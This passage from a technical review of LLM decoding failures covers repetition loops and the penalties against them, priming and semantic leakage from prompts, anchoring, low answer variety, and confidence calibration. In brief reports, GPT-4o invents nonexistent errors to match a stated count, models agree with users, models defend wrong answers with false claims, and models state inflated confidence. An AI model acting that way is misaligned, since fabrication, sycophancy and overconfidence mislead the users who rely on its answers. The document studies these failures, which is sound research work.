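A frequency penalty keeps growing only if the software counts tokens over the whole text. By default, llama.cpp counts only the last 64 tokens, so a token that occurs once in a 30-token loop never counts more than three times. In Chen and Wang's test, a frequency penalty of 0.5 with this short window left no exit from most passages in 10 of the 11 models. Counting over the whole text eventually opened an exit from every passage.

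Penalizing repeated tokens can greatly reduce accuracy because a correct derivation also uses the same symbols many times. On MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, Xie and colleagues found that a frequency penalty cut the 7B distilled Qwen model's accuracy from 91% to 44%. A repetition penalty lowered it to 87% and a presence penalty to 90%.

### DRY and its blind spot

DRY targets repeated sequences, so it interferes less with the ordinary reuse of single tokens. Weidmann and colleagues tested it on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With DRY, the share of tokens that extended an earlier match of at least four tokens fell from 12.4% to 6.5%. A control that changed the logits equally often, but regardless of matches, had almost no effect. In blind comparisons of how well formatting was preserved, people preferred DRY in 64% of cases and a repetition penalty in 8%.

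In Roush and colleagues' 16,000-token fiction test, the DRY penalty reduced looping without improving quality. With eight of the models at T = 1, it cut the share of texts ending in a loop from 95–100% to 27–38%, depending on the truncation rule, while graded quality changed by at most 0.2 points out of 10. The test exaggerates how often models loop because they couldn't end the text. In a related test, where models could stop and the program then prompted them to continue, the loop rate with top-p was 50% instead of 95%.

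DRY also misses many loops in structured text. To protect formatting, it stops matching at "sequence breakers", which by default are line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks. JSON data contains one of these every few tokens, so matches stay short however often a record repeats. If the longest stretch without a breaker has g tokens, and g is at least 3, the default settings limit the penalty to

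0.8 × 1.75^(g−3)

DRY's penalty is limited to 4.3 for a stretch of six tokens and 13.1 for a stretch of eight. After 200 repetitions, the typical repeated token's lead exceeded 4.3 in ten of Chen and Wang's 11 models, but 13.1 in only two. When six models generated text freely, all 199 loops that survived DRY had stretches of seven tokens or fewer.

Chen and Wang's count term closes this gap. It counts how often the same token has already followed the same 24 tokens, ignoring breakers. From the second occurrence onward, it subtracts a penalty that starts at 0.8 and triples each time. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, 319 loops reached the limit with the developers' or other standard settings, 150 with DRY, and none with DRY and the count term.

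Studies conflict on whether DRY reduces accuracy. Weidmann and colleagues found no loss on school math for Llama-3-70B, while Chen and Wang found losses of 2.5 to 14.2 points on school and competition math with much smaller models. Chen and Wang attribute the losses to DRY penalizing repetition after only a few matching tokens, because derivations constantly reuse expressions. The difference in model size may explain the conflict, but neither study tested this directly. When the count term was used without DRY's own penalty, accuracy stayed at its original level and only one of the 1,800 outputs looped to the limit.

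Neither version works well when a user asks for exact repetition. On tasks such as copying a sentence several times, DRY reduced the success rate from over 90% to about 10%. Llama-3.1-8B never completed a song with a repeated chorus under DRY, although it succeeded 70% of the time without it.

### Training against repetition

Older methods changed the model itself. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2019, adds a penalty to the training loss when the model assigns high probability to unwanted tokens, such as those already in the text. For each unwanted token c, the added loss is −ln(1 − p(c)), which is close to zero when p(c) is small and grows without limit as p(c) approaches 1.

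DITTO, from Xu and colleagues' work on self-reinforcement, targets loops more specifically. It trains the model on artificially repeated sentences to lower a sentence's probability with each repetition, whereas models normally raise it. Both methods predate today's reasoning models, whose loops often begin with reworded ideas, so their success on exact repetition may not carry over.

### Cutting, restarting and length caps

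Once a detector finds a loop, the program can remove the repetition and ask the model to finish. Xie and colleagues cut the trace after two repeated passages in a row, then prompt the model to continue for up to a fixed number of further tokens. At temperature 0.6, cutting alone lowered the 7B model's accuracy on school math from 90% to 78%, and restarting brought it back to 90%.

With greedy decoding, the method shortened this model's answers to graduate-level science questions by 54%, but accuracy fell from 45.0% to 42.4%, a difference of five questions out of 198. At temperature 0.6, it shortened them by only 14%, with no loss of accuracy. A wrong cut can also do more harm at that temperature. On AIME 2025, only 14% of passages after the cutting point were repetitive at temperature 0.6, compared with 82% under greedy decoding, so many of these traces had recovered by themselves. Some traces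 also fell into a new loop after the restart.

Duan and colleagues instead insert an instruction telling the model to conclude and answer. With this instruction, 80% of the 7B distilled Qwen model's sentence loops ended properly, and 88% did when the early detector triggered it. They measured whether the model finished its reasoning, which doesn't show whether the answer was right.

Duan, Shieh and colleagues compared raising the temperature with summarizing the history as ways to reduce loops in agents. A higher temperature lowered the loop rate from 26.7% to 22.9% in an 8-billion-parameter model and from 13.7% to 8.2% in a 30-billion-parameter coding model. Summaries lowered it slightly less, to 24.5% and 9.6%, but better preserved the success rate of strong models, possibly because summarizing removes the repeated actions from the context.

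A length cap limits how long any loop can run and needs no detector, but it also cuts off long answers that were making progress. Software should at least label an output that reached the cap as incomplete, so that nobody mistakes unfinished reasoning for an answer.

### A production case

*Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (Wang, Zou and Min, 2025) describes a system at a Chinese software company that explained the code of financial transactions in batches of 20. In 75% to 80% of runs, the model got stuck repeating itself, and processing time rose from 28 minutes to between 40 and 160. The model repeated business rules, the name of a called method, or the closing lines of a diagram.

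A presence penalty of 1.2 stopped only the repeated business rules. Beam search with five candidates stopped all three kinds of loop, but only with a setting called early stopping, which ends the search once five candidates are complete. Without it, 60% of runs still had repetition. Early stopping leaves the model's tendency to loop unchanged, and probably works because a looping candidate never finishes, so ending the search early favours texts that have ended.

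The team also fine-tuned the model on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer a clean answer over one with 2, 4, 8 or 16 repetitions. This greatly reduced all three kinds of loop and took 15 to 18 GPU-hours for each. The team expects to retrain when new kinds appear.

### Removing the cause

Penalties, restarts and caps save tokens and may let the model finish, but they don't remove the cause of the loop. If the model looped because it couldn't find a step, they don't teach it that step. Sampling at T = 1 removes the cause only if greedy decoding was exaggerating tiny errors in the probabilities.

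Training against repetition worked in the production system because the model had usually written valid content before it began to repeat, so it mainly had to learn to stop. A model that loops on a hard proof because it cannot find a missing step may also learn to stop, but it may still be unable to find the step and give a wrong answer instead.

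## How words in the prompt prime the output

A loop feeds on text that the model itself has written. Words in the prompt can also steer the output, even when they have nothing to do with the question. If a sentence about a purple fence comes before "The soup was too", the model might give "purple" a probability of 8% instead of 3%. This is priming, and its size is the difference between two probabilities:

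priming effect = P(output | prompt with the added words) − P(output | prompt without them)

In the soup example, it is 5 percentage points. The formula applies to any added words, including "Answer in French", which would change nearly every output. A change counts as priming only if the added words shouldn't matter to the answer, which can't be determined from the formula.

### When words should not matter

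One test for priming is whether the added words would give a careful person doing the same task a good reason to change the answer. An instruction does because it changes the task, and relevant evidence does because it changes what is probably true. Sycophancy, which is agreeing with users to please them, is harder to separate from priming because pleasing the user isn't a good reason either. But sycophancy depends on whose opinion the words express. If an estimate changes after "I think it's 40" but not after "A wheel of fortune stopped at 40", the cause is sycophancy or trust in the user.

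| Added words | Task | Is a change priming? |
|---|---|---|
| "He likes koalas." | Name his favourite food | Yes, if the answer moves towards eucalyptus |
| "In Russia, the primary language is Russian." | Complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" | Mostly no, because the words show that the sentence is about real languages and not, say, love. Extra probability for "Russian" is priming |
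| "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store." | Guess the person's gender | Partly, because such shops do have more female customers |
| "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." | Guess the person's gender | Almost entirely |
| "A reliable source says 49 days." | Estimate a length of time | No, this is evidence, even if it is wrong |
| "This text has exactly six errors." | List the errors | Unclear |

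Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, tested the effect of misstating the number of errors in 123 short passages, using prompts that gave a number either two too high or two too low. This difference of four changed the number of errors reported by an average of 3.3 to 3.7 for GPT and Claude models, but by only about 0.2 for Gemini models. In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When the prompt said there were six, it listed the same one and made up five more.

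Telling a proofreader that a text has six errors gives them a reason to look harder, but not to invent errors. Some of the change is therefore unjustified, but as Yang acknowledges, the experiment can't separate the effect of the number itself from imitation or obedience. Presenting the same number as the result of a dice roll would help separate them.

### Words that appear in the prompt become more likely

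In the simplest kind of priming, words in the prompt become more likely in the output even if they are unrelated to the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, put a short text before factual questions and recorded how the logits changed in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. The text was a true statement on the same topic, a true statement on another topic, a false statement or a single random word. In every case, the words in the added text became more likely as answers, an effect the researchers call contextual entrainment. A word such as "Promotion", placed before a question about the colour of mangoes, typically started with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and could become 10 to 100 times as likely.

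Entrainment needs only one earlier mention of a token. Copying by induction heads also requires the text to repeat the token that came before the copied one, and self-reinforcement builds up over many repetitions. Meaning still affects how strong entrainment is. Before a question about Greece, the false statement "Japan is in Africa" raised the probability of "Africa" more than the true statement "Japan is in Asia" raised that of "Asia".

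In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested whether these shifts change complete answers. They put sentences such as "Paris is part of France" before questions such as "Which country is Tokyo in?" Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79% to 45%. Its instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow requests, fell only from 79% to 73%, and the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B lost no accuracy. With the false statement "Tokyo is part of France", the two Llama versions fell to 22% and 55%. These larger drops are weaker evidence of priming, because the sentence makes a claim about the answer that a model might reasonably give some weight.

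The same distinction helps explain why, in one older family of models, larger models were better at rejecting bad evidence but more strongly primed by irrelevant words. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah et al., 2026) measured entrainment in models from this family with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false statement about the answer raised the logit of the false answer by 9.7 in the smallest model and 2.3 in the largest. A random word raised its own logit by 0.8 in the smallest model, which roughly doubled its odds, and by 2.0 in the largest, which multiplied its odds by about seven.

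Newer models show a mixed trend too. Among the Qwen3 models that Liu and Chu tested, larger ones were slightly less likely to repeat a sentence from the prompt, but the sentence had more influence on other statements about similar topics. Neither study tested a model with more than 72 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about today's largest models.

### Related meanings leak into the answer

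Priming can also favour words that never appeared in the prompt. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024), in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, call this semantic leakage. Told that a man likes yellow and asked for his job, GPT-4o answered "school bus driver". The researchers wrote 109 such prompts, each with a control that left out the irrelevant concept, and drew ten answers per prompt at each of four temperatures. Their Leak-Rate is the share of pairs in which the answer to the full prompt is closer in meaning to the concept than the control answer is. Without leakage it would be 50%. For GPT-4o it was between 70% and 85%, depending on the similarity measure, and all 13 models scored above 60%.

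The Leak-Rate counts a slight drift the same as an absurd answer, so it measures how often answers move towards the concept, but not how far. The researchers also chose concepts with strong associations, which makes the rate higher than it would be for ordinary prompts.

One explanation is that the model builds a profile of the person and exaggerates what a preference for yellow reveals. Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this in *Guilt by Association* by giving the preference to someone else, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

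They then tested gender stereotypes, using 124 concepts such as cosmetics stores and hardware stores. With a neutral sentence about someone walking down the street, the models guessed "female" in 14% of answers. This rose to 35% when the person only passed or encountered something stereotypically female. Averaged over male and female concepts, the shift was 73% as large as when the person used the shop or took part in the activity. Since walking past a shop is almost no evidence of gender, most of the ordinary stereotype effect may come from the presence of the word alone. However, the control sentences were not a perfect match, as gender-neutral concepts also moved the pronoun probabilities slightly towards "she".

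Irrelevant sentiment in a prompt also makes the output more emotional, according to *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025). Negative sentiment had the larger effect, and prompting didn't solve the problem. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) found that when a model was explicitly told to keep a word secret, the word still influenced the themes of its unrelated creative writing.

### Irrelevant numbers as anchors

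Psychologists have long known that an arbitrary number can pull people's estimates towards it, an effect called anchoring. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested recent models on 50 factual quantities. The prompt mentioned a number that was either 1.5 times the true value or the true value divided by 1.5. In one version the number came from a random-number generator, and in the other from a reliable source. Jhang measured the pull as

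anchoring index = (ln high estimate − ln low estimate) / (ln high anchor − ln low anchor)

The high and low estimates are the model's answers after the high and low anchors. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and 1 means the estimates moved as far apart as the anchors, which differed by a factor of 2.25. With random numbers, Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95, so its two estimates typically differed by a factor of about 2.15. For gpt-oss-120b the index was 0.04, so its estimates typically differed by about 3%. The estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 also moved little.

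These low scores don't prove that strong models resist anchors. A model that can recall the answer doesn't need to estimate it, and Jhang found in screening that GPT-6.1 Sol and two Gemini configurations could recall too many of the answers for a proper test. Judgements with no known answer are a better test. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the prompt mentioned the sum of two dice before describing a shoplifting case that stayed the same. Changing the sum changed the average sentence implied by the choices of Jev, a decision model.

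Extra reasoning may not help. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), the reasoning version of a model family was never less biased than the non-reasoning version. Asking models to restate the anchor before answering reduced its effect on all five test questions, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant with so few questions, and the effect grew in one model.

### What decoding shows and hides

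Priming changes the model's distribution, and the decoding policy determines how much of the change a user sees. Suppose a model must answer A or B, and irrelevant words raise the probability of A from 45% to 55%. Greedy decoding then always answers A instead of B, while sampling at T = 1 gives A ten more times per hundred draws on average. If the words instead raise the probability of A from 10% to 40%, the change is three times as large, but greedy decoding still answers B, so the effect doesn't show up in a test that uses greedy decoding.

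With two options, dividing the logits by T raises the odds to the power 1/T, which gives the effects at other temperatures.

| Probability of A at T = 1, without and with the words | Effect with greedy decoding | Effect at T = 0.5 | Effect at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% to 55% | 100 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| 10% to 40% | 0 | 30 points | 30 points |
| 70% to 90% | 0 | 14 points | 20 points |

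Niu and colleagues found that, on questions about capital cities, distracting text moved the average rank of the distracting word in Llama-3.1-8B from about 1,757th to 38th. The correct answer still ranked first, so greedy decoding would have shown no change in these answers. Yang's test used temperature 0, which can instead make an effect look stronger than it is. GPT-5.4 repeated the inflated error count for every passage, but this could happen whether the count had a probability of 51% or 99%.

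The two kinds of error can cancel out over many prompts. If priming adds 10 points to every prompt and the starting probabilities are spread evenly, about a tenth of the prompts cross 50%, and the greedy average is about right. But starting probabilities are rarely spread evenly. If the model is confident on most prompts, few will cross the threshold and a greedy test will miss most of the effect, while a test set of close calls will exaggerate it. This may be why Gonen and colleagues found the most leakage at temperature 0 in the Llama models, although the GPT models showed no clear trend.

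A given increase in A's logit relative to B's also changes A's probability more when the two are about equally likely. An increase of 0.4 raises A's probability from 45% to 55%, but would raise a probability of 5% only to 7.3%.

Truncation adds another threshold. With min-p at 0.1 and a top token at 50%, the cutoff is 5%. If priming raises a word from 4% to 6%, the word goes from never appearing to appearing in more than 6% of draws. A primed word that stays below the cutoff never appears, even if its probability has grown a lot. Rewording the prompt can likewise multiply the risk of a rare harmful output without changing the greedy answer.

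### How to measure priming

A good test compares pairs of prompts that differ only in the words under suspicion. Deleting the words isn't enough, because this also shortens the prompt and moves everything after them. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) used 100 multiple-choice estimation questions, each preceded by a number in an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine. To avoid the problem with deletion, they replaced the number in the control with a string of X's of the same token length.

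They put the nine answer options in 20 different orders, because models can favour a letter or a position, and read each option's probability directly from the model. They then used these probabilities to calculate a weighted average answer. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, low anchors lowered this average by 14% of the range between the lowest and highest options, and high anchors raised it by 20%. In the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the shifts were 6% and 2%. Since the anchor was always one of the options, entrainment could explain part of this effect. The model may favour 49 because "49" has just appeared in the prompt, even if its estimate of the true value has not risen.

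A string of X's is neutral but odd, and an ordinary word can itself prime certain answers. Using several controls reduces the risk that the difference comes from one of them. Another option is to compare two versions of the suspect words. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) does this by replacing a low number with a high one. This keeps the prompts closely matched, but can't show whether one number or both moved the answer.

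Suppose a company uses a model to approve or reject expense claims and wants to know whether the word "red" makes rejection more likely. It could add "The office door is red" to a claim and compare the result with adding "The office door is wide", after checking that both sentences have the same number of tokens. If the model is open-weight and answers in one token, the company can read the probabilities directly, without sampling. Many closed models don't provide these probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for temperature, top-p and token probabilities from requests that use reasoning, so for those requests developers have to estimate the effect from repeated draws.

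This takes more draws than most studies use. With n draws for each version, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

If two versions of a prompt produce a given output with probabilities of 45% and 55%, the standard error of the measured difference is 22 percentage points with 10 draws per version and 7 points with 100. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 390 draws per version.

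Spreading these draws over many paraphrases and claims is better than taking them all from one prompt. Twenty paraphrases with 20 draws each also show whether the effect comes from the word "red" or from one particular sentence. The company should calculate the difference for each pair and base the margin of error on how much the 20 differences vary. Treating all 400 draws as independent would make the margin of error too small if the effect varies between paraphrases.

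Two further checks are useful. Running the control against itself shows how much the answers change for reasons other than the prompt's wording. This matters especially in greedy tests, where serving nondeterminism can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Repeating the test with the deployed decoding policy shows the effect users will see, while sampling at T = 1 without truncation shows the shift in the model's own distribution.

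### Is sensitivity to context a fault?

Models are useful because they respond to context. If they ignored surrounding words, they couldn't learn from examples or work out what an ambiguous question means. Niu and colleagues found that a "distracting" statement on the same topic often made the correct answer more likely, as in the example about Argentina.

A stronger version of the objection is that leakage may be good prediction. Writers usually mention details for a reason, so a story that mentions koalas is probably more likely than most to mention eucalyptus later, even if a different character is eating. Chen and colleagues' experiment with two names rules out a profile of one person as the only cause, but not this explanation. Whether priming is harmful therefore depends on the task as well as the model. In fiction, such a link may even be welcome, but it is a fault when the user wants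 a fact or a judgement about a real person, because storytellers' habits are not evidence for either.

Some evidence suggests that switching off a small share of a model's attention heads can reduce priming while preserving the benefits of context. Niu and colleagues switched off 36 of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, chosen for their role in entrainment on capital-city questions. The distracting words fell most of the way back to their original ranks, while performance on tasks that require learning from examples dropped by at most about 3 points. They found a different set of heads for each type of question, which would make the method hard to use in practice. Liu and Chu identified a shared set of 2% to 4% of heads that worked across question types, but switching it off only halved entrainment and lowered accuracy on questions without added text by an average of 2.3 points.

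OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its newest models. According to its guide, GPT-6 Astra follows long instructions better but also reacts more strongly to whatever else its context contains. If a skill file, a document of instructions for an agent, is vague or contradictory, the model may stop work early. Here the model follows instructions too readily, which isn't strictly priming, and the guide gives no measurements. Still, an agent reads many files that its user never checks, and OpenAI strongly recommends auditing them for instructions that could affect the model's behaviour. Such an audit would not catch a stray number or a suggestive word, which only a paired test can reveal.

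## Confident repetition and overconfidence

Confident repetition is a failure in which a model keeps giving the same answer even though that answer is wrong or many others would be just as good. It is the opposite of priming, which changes answers that should stay the same. The phrase is not a settled technical term, but researchers have narrower terms for parts of it, such as "mode collapse" for a lack of variety in open-ended answers and "self-consistent error" for a wrong answer that the model gives on every draw.

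### Across draws and across turns

Separate draws start from the same prompt and don't affect one another. If they all give the same answer, that answer probably has a high probability under the decoding policy. An answer with a probability of 95% will appear in all ten of ten draws about 60% of the time.

In a conversation, the model's earlier answer is part of the text it continues, so a mistake can make the model more likely to repeat it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), by Muru Zhang and colleagues, ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with false claims, many of which they could recognize as false when asked separately. Self-conditioning in long tasks is a similar effect. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* found no self-conditioning in models that reasoned first, so the 2023 results may overstate the problem for reasoning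 models.

A user can often escape a mistake that persists across turns by starting a new conversation. But a new conversation only samples the model again, so it doesn't help if the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time.

### How similar are separate draws?

In *Artificial Hivemind* (NeurIPS 2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a motto for a social media page. They drew 50 answers per request from each model at temperature 1 with top-p 0.9 and compared the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

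A similarity of 0.8 doesn't mean that two answers contain the same idea. Jiang and colleagues' reference range of 0.1 to 0.2 came from randomly paired answers, usually to different requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

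Some unexplained similarity remains. When Jiang and colleagues tried min-p at temperature 2, 61% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Counting ideas directly avoids the problem with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 recent models, and in 90.2% of 2,150 answers from 43 of the models in the original study. This is strong evidence of concentration, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity and might also choose it often.

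Jiang and colleagues sampled with top-p 0.9, which removes up to a tenth of the probability at every token and often leaves only a few candidates. Part of the measured sameness may therefore come from the decoding policy, although they called their settings "maximally aggressive sampling".

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers to each of 1,100 prompts at temperature 1, as a best case for variety. It counted two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A trained classifier judged this and agreed with human labels 79% of the time. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.9 distinct answers in ten draws, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8.

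Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five published answers, while eight people named eight different cars. Asked to imagine rolling a 20-sided die five times, GPT-4o gave only numbers from 13 to 17. Five rolls of a fair die would all land in that range about once in a thousand tries.

These models are now old, and variety alone isn't a sign of quality. Llama-3.2-1B gave 6.7 distinct answers, but the whole set scored lower for usefulness than GPT-4o's. Repetition can also be desirable, since a shopper may want the same car recommendation every time, and a patient should get the same correct dose. But if millions of people ask a question of taste, a single repeated answer could narrow what they choose.

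The models could produce other answers when the context required it. When Zhang and colleagues kept the earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time, all three models they tested this way roughly matched the variety of the human writers. Asking for novelty in the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, helped only a little.

Schaeffer and colleagues got a larger effect on some measures by telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers that could be classified, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and twice as many answers couldn't be classified.

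### How post-training narrows the choice

Developers use post-training to teach a model to follow requests, usually after it has learned to predict text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that post-training reduces the variety of a model's responses because it tends to associate each prompt with a single high-scoring response, even when several are reasonable.

The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning shows how. Developers often reward good answers while penalizing the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. The ideal result of this training is

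new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(y)/β)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, and β sets the strength of the penalty for change. Suppose two jokes each have a probability of 50%, and the reward for one is 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the odds of the higher-reward joke rise by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4, and its probability becomes 88%. With β = 0.05, its probability becomes 98%. A small difference in reward can thus make one answer nearly certain, and sampling at T = 1 will accurately reproduce the model's skewed probabilities.

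NoveltyBench doesn't test this explanation directly, because it doesn't compare models before and after post-training. A metaphor could also dominate simply because it is common in the original training text.

### ChatGPT's goblins

A verbal habit in ChatGPT is a better-documented case of learned repetition. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mostly in metaphors. One "little goblin" in an answer was harmless, but the habit became hard to miss over many conversations.

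OpenAI traced the goblin mentions to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Its rate per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

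The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks the habit carried over during reinforcement learning and then grew stronger because some of the model's answers that mentioned goblins were reused as training examples.

OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the habit returned. OpenAI then added an instruction against it to Codex, its coding agent.

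OpenAI's account of ChatGPT's overuse of "goblin" doesn't mention decoding settings, so it isn't an experiment on sampling. Still, the habit persisted through ordinary use, and it came from probabilities the model learned in training, so sampling another answer wouldn't remove it. A token penalty could have banned "goblin", but that wouldn't have stopped the excess of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons that OpenAI also found.

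### Measuring overconfidence

The repeated goblins were a matter of style, but with factual answers it also matters whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) defines overconfidence on a set of questions as average confidence minus accuracy. If a model states 95% confidence in each of 100 answers and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 25 percentage points.

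Models usually state different levels of confidence for different answers. The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Group b contains n_b of the N answers. Suppose the same model gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and gets 55 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 25 points in the first group and 5 in the second. The groups are the same size, so the ECE is the average of the two gaps, 15 points.

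A low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence scores help tell right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that always states its overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, but gives right and wrong answers the same score. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when the scores carry no information about correctness and 1 when every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one.

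The Brier score reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and a model that stated 100% for every right answer and 0% for every wrong one would score 0. In the first example, stating 95% every time gives a score of 0.27, while stating 70% every time gives 0.21.

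### Three sources of confidence scores

Researchers get confidence scores from three main sources.

| Source | How to get a score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Read the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Different wordings of one answer split the probability, and some providers don't supply the numbers |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | The percentage is generated text and may follow habits from training |
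| Agreement between draws | Calculate the share of draws that match the main answer | It takes many draws and depends on the decoding policy |

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) warns that a stated percentage may partly reflect how fluent the preceding reasoning is. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B stated the highest level of confidence on 97.7% of questions and got 57.2% right. Its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. A score based on its token probabilities reached 0.70, and a classifier that used the network's internal state reached up to 0.84. The network evidently held information about its likely errors that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

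No source of confidence estimates is best everywhere. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites one study that favours stated confidence, another that favours token probabilities for less common questions, and a third that favours agreement. The paper also found that the ranking of these sources can change with the method of comparison, even when the answers are the same.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, compared three measures of confidence on 50 GPQA science questions. The correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether its answer was right. With only 50 questions, these differences are well within the margin of error. Combining the three measures reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.13, from at least 0.30 for each one alone.

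### What reasoning does to confidence

When a model reasons before it answers, token probabilities and agreement measure different things. If r stands for one possible line of reasoning, the overall probability of an answer is

P(answer) = Σ_r P(r) × P(answer | r)

Reading the token probabilities after the reasoning gives only P(answer | r), the probability of the answer given the reasoning r that the model happened to write. Agreement between draws estimates P(answer), because each draw can follow different reasoning. Suppose 60% of draws follow reasoning that makes A 99% likely, and 40% follow reasoning that makes B 99% likely. The token probability of the answer given will then usually be 99%, but only about 60% of draws will answer A.

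Results from models that process both images and text fit this explanation. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning usually worsened the calibration of scores based on token probabilities. For one model on visual math questions, reasoning raised the ECE of these scores from 0.047 to 0.200. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 combinations of model and dataset where the comparison was possible. Token probabilities had the lowest ECE in 13 of 16 cases without reasoning, and agreement had the lowest in 13 of 16 with it.

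Stated confidence seems to be more informative in reasoning models. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, its average correlation with accuracy was 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.48 for the other models. A high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence, since a model whose stated confidence is always 20 points too high can have a correlation of 1. Overconfidence also grew as the tasks became harder. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* hypothesizes that longer reasoning inflates stated confidence by making the text more self-consistent.

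Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the training rewarded justified confidence and penalized confident errors. After training, the model stated low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong, and its reasoning accuracy didn't fall.

### Do agreeing draws make an answer likely to be right?

Many systems accept an answer if several draws agree on it. The reasoning behind this has three premises:

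1. The draws agree because the model itself strongly favours one answer.
2. A model favours right answers more strongly than wrong ones, so its errors vary more between draws.
3. The model is right often enough on this kind of question for agreement to make the answer probably right.

A low temperature can make the first premise false. Suppose the answer depends on one token, and the model gives A a probability of 60% and B 40%. Sampling at T = 0.5 squares each probability and then rescales them, so A's probability rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%.

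| Decoding policy | A | B | Chance that ten draws all give A |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.6% |
| T = 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 2.5% |
| T = 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 29% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row. Ten identical greedy answers contain little more information than one. Truncation can also make repeated answers identical, because top-p 0.9 removes B whenever A has at least 90% of the probability. Agreement is therefore evidence about the model's own probabilities only when the decoding policy is known. The simplest policy for measuring agreement is T = 1 without truncation.

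Even at T = 1, many errors recur across draws. Ding analyzed 265,000 draws that 53 members of a graduate course had collected from GPT-4.1 models at that temperature, with 50 draws per question. Agreement among draws correlated positively with correctness in every comparison, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The table shows how often the majority answer on GPQA was right.

| Model | Right, all questions | Share of questions with at least 80% agreement | Right on those questions |
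|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, asked to reason | 58% | 59% | 72% |
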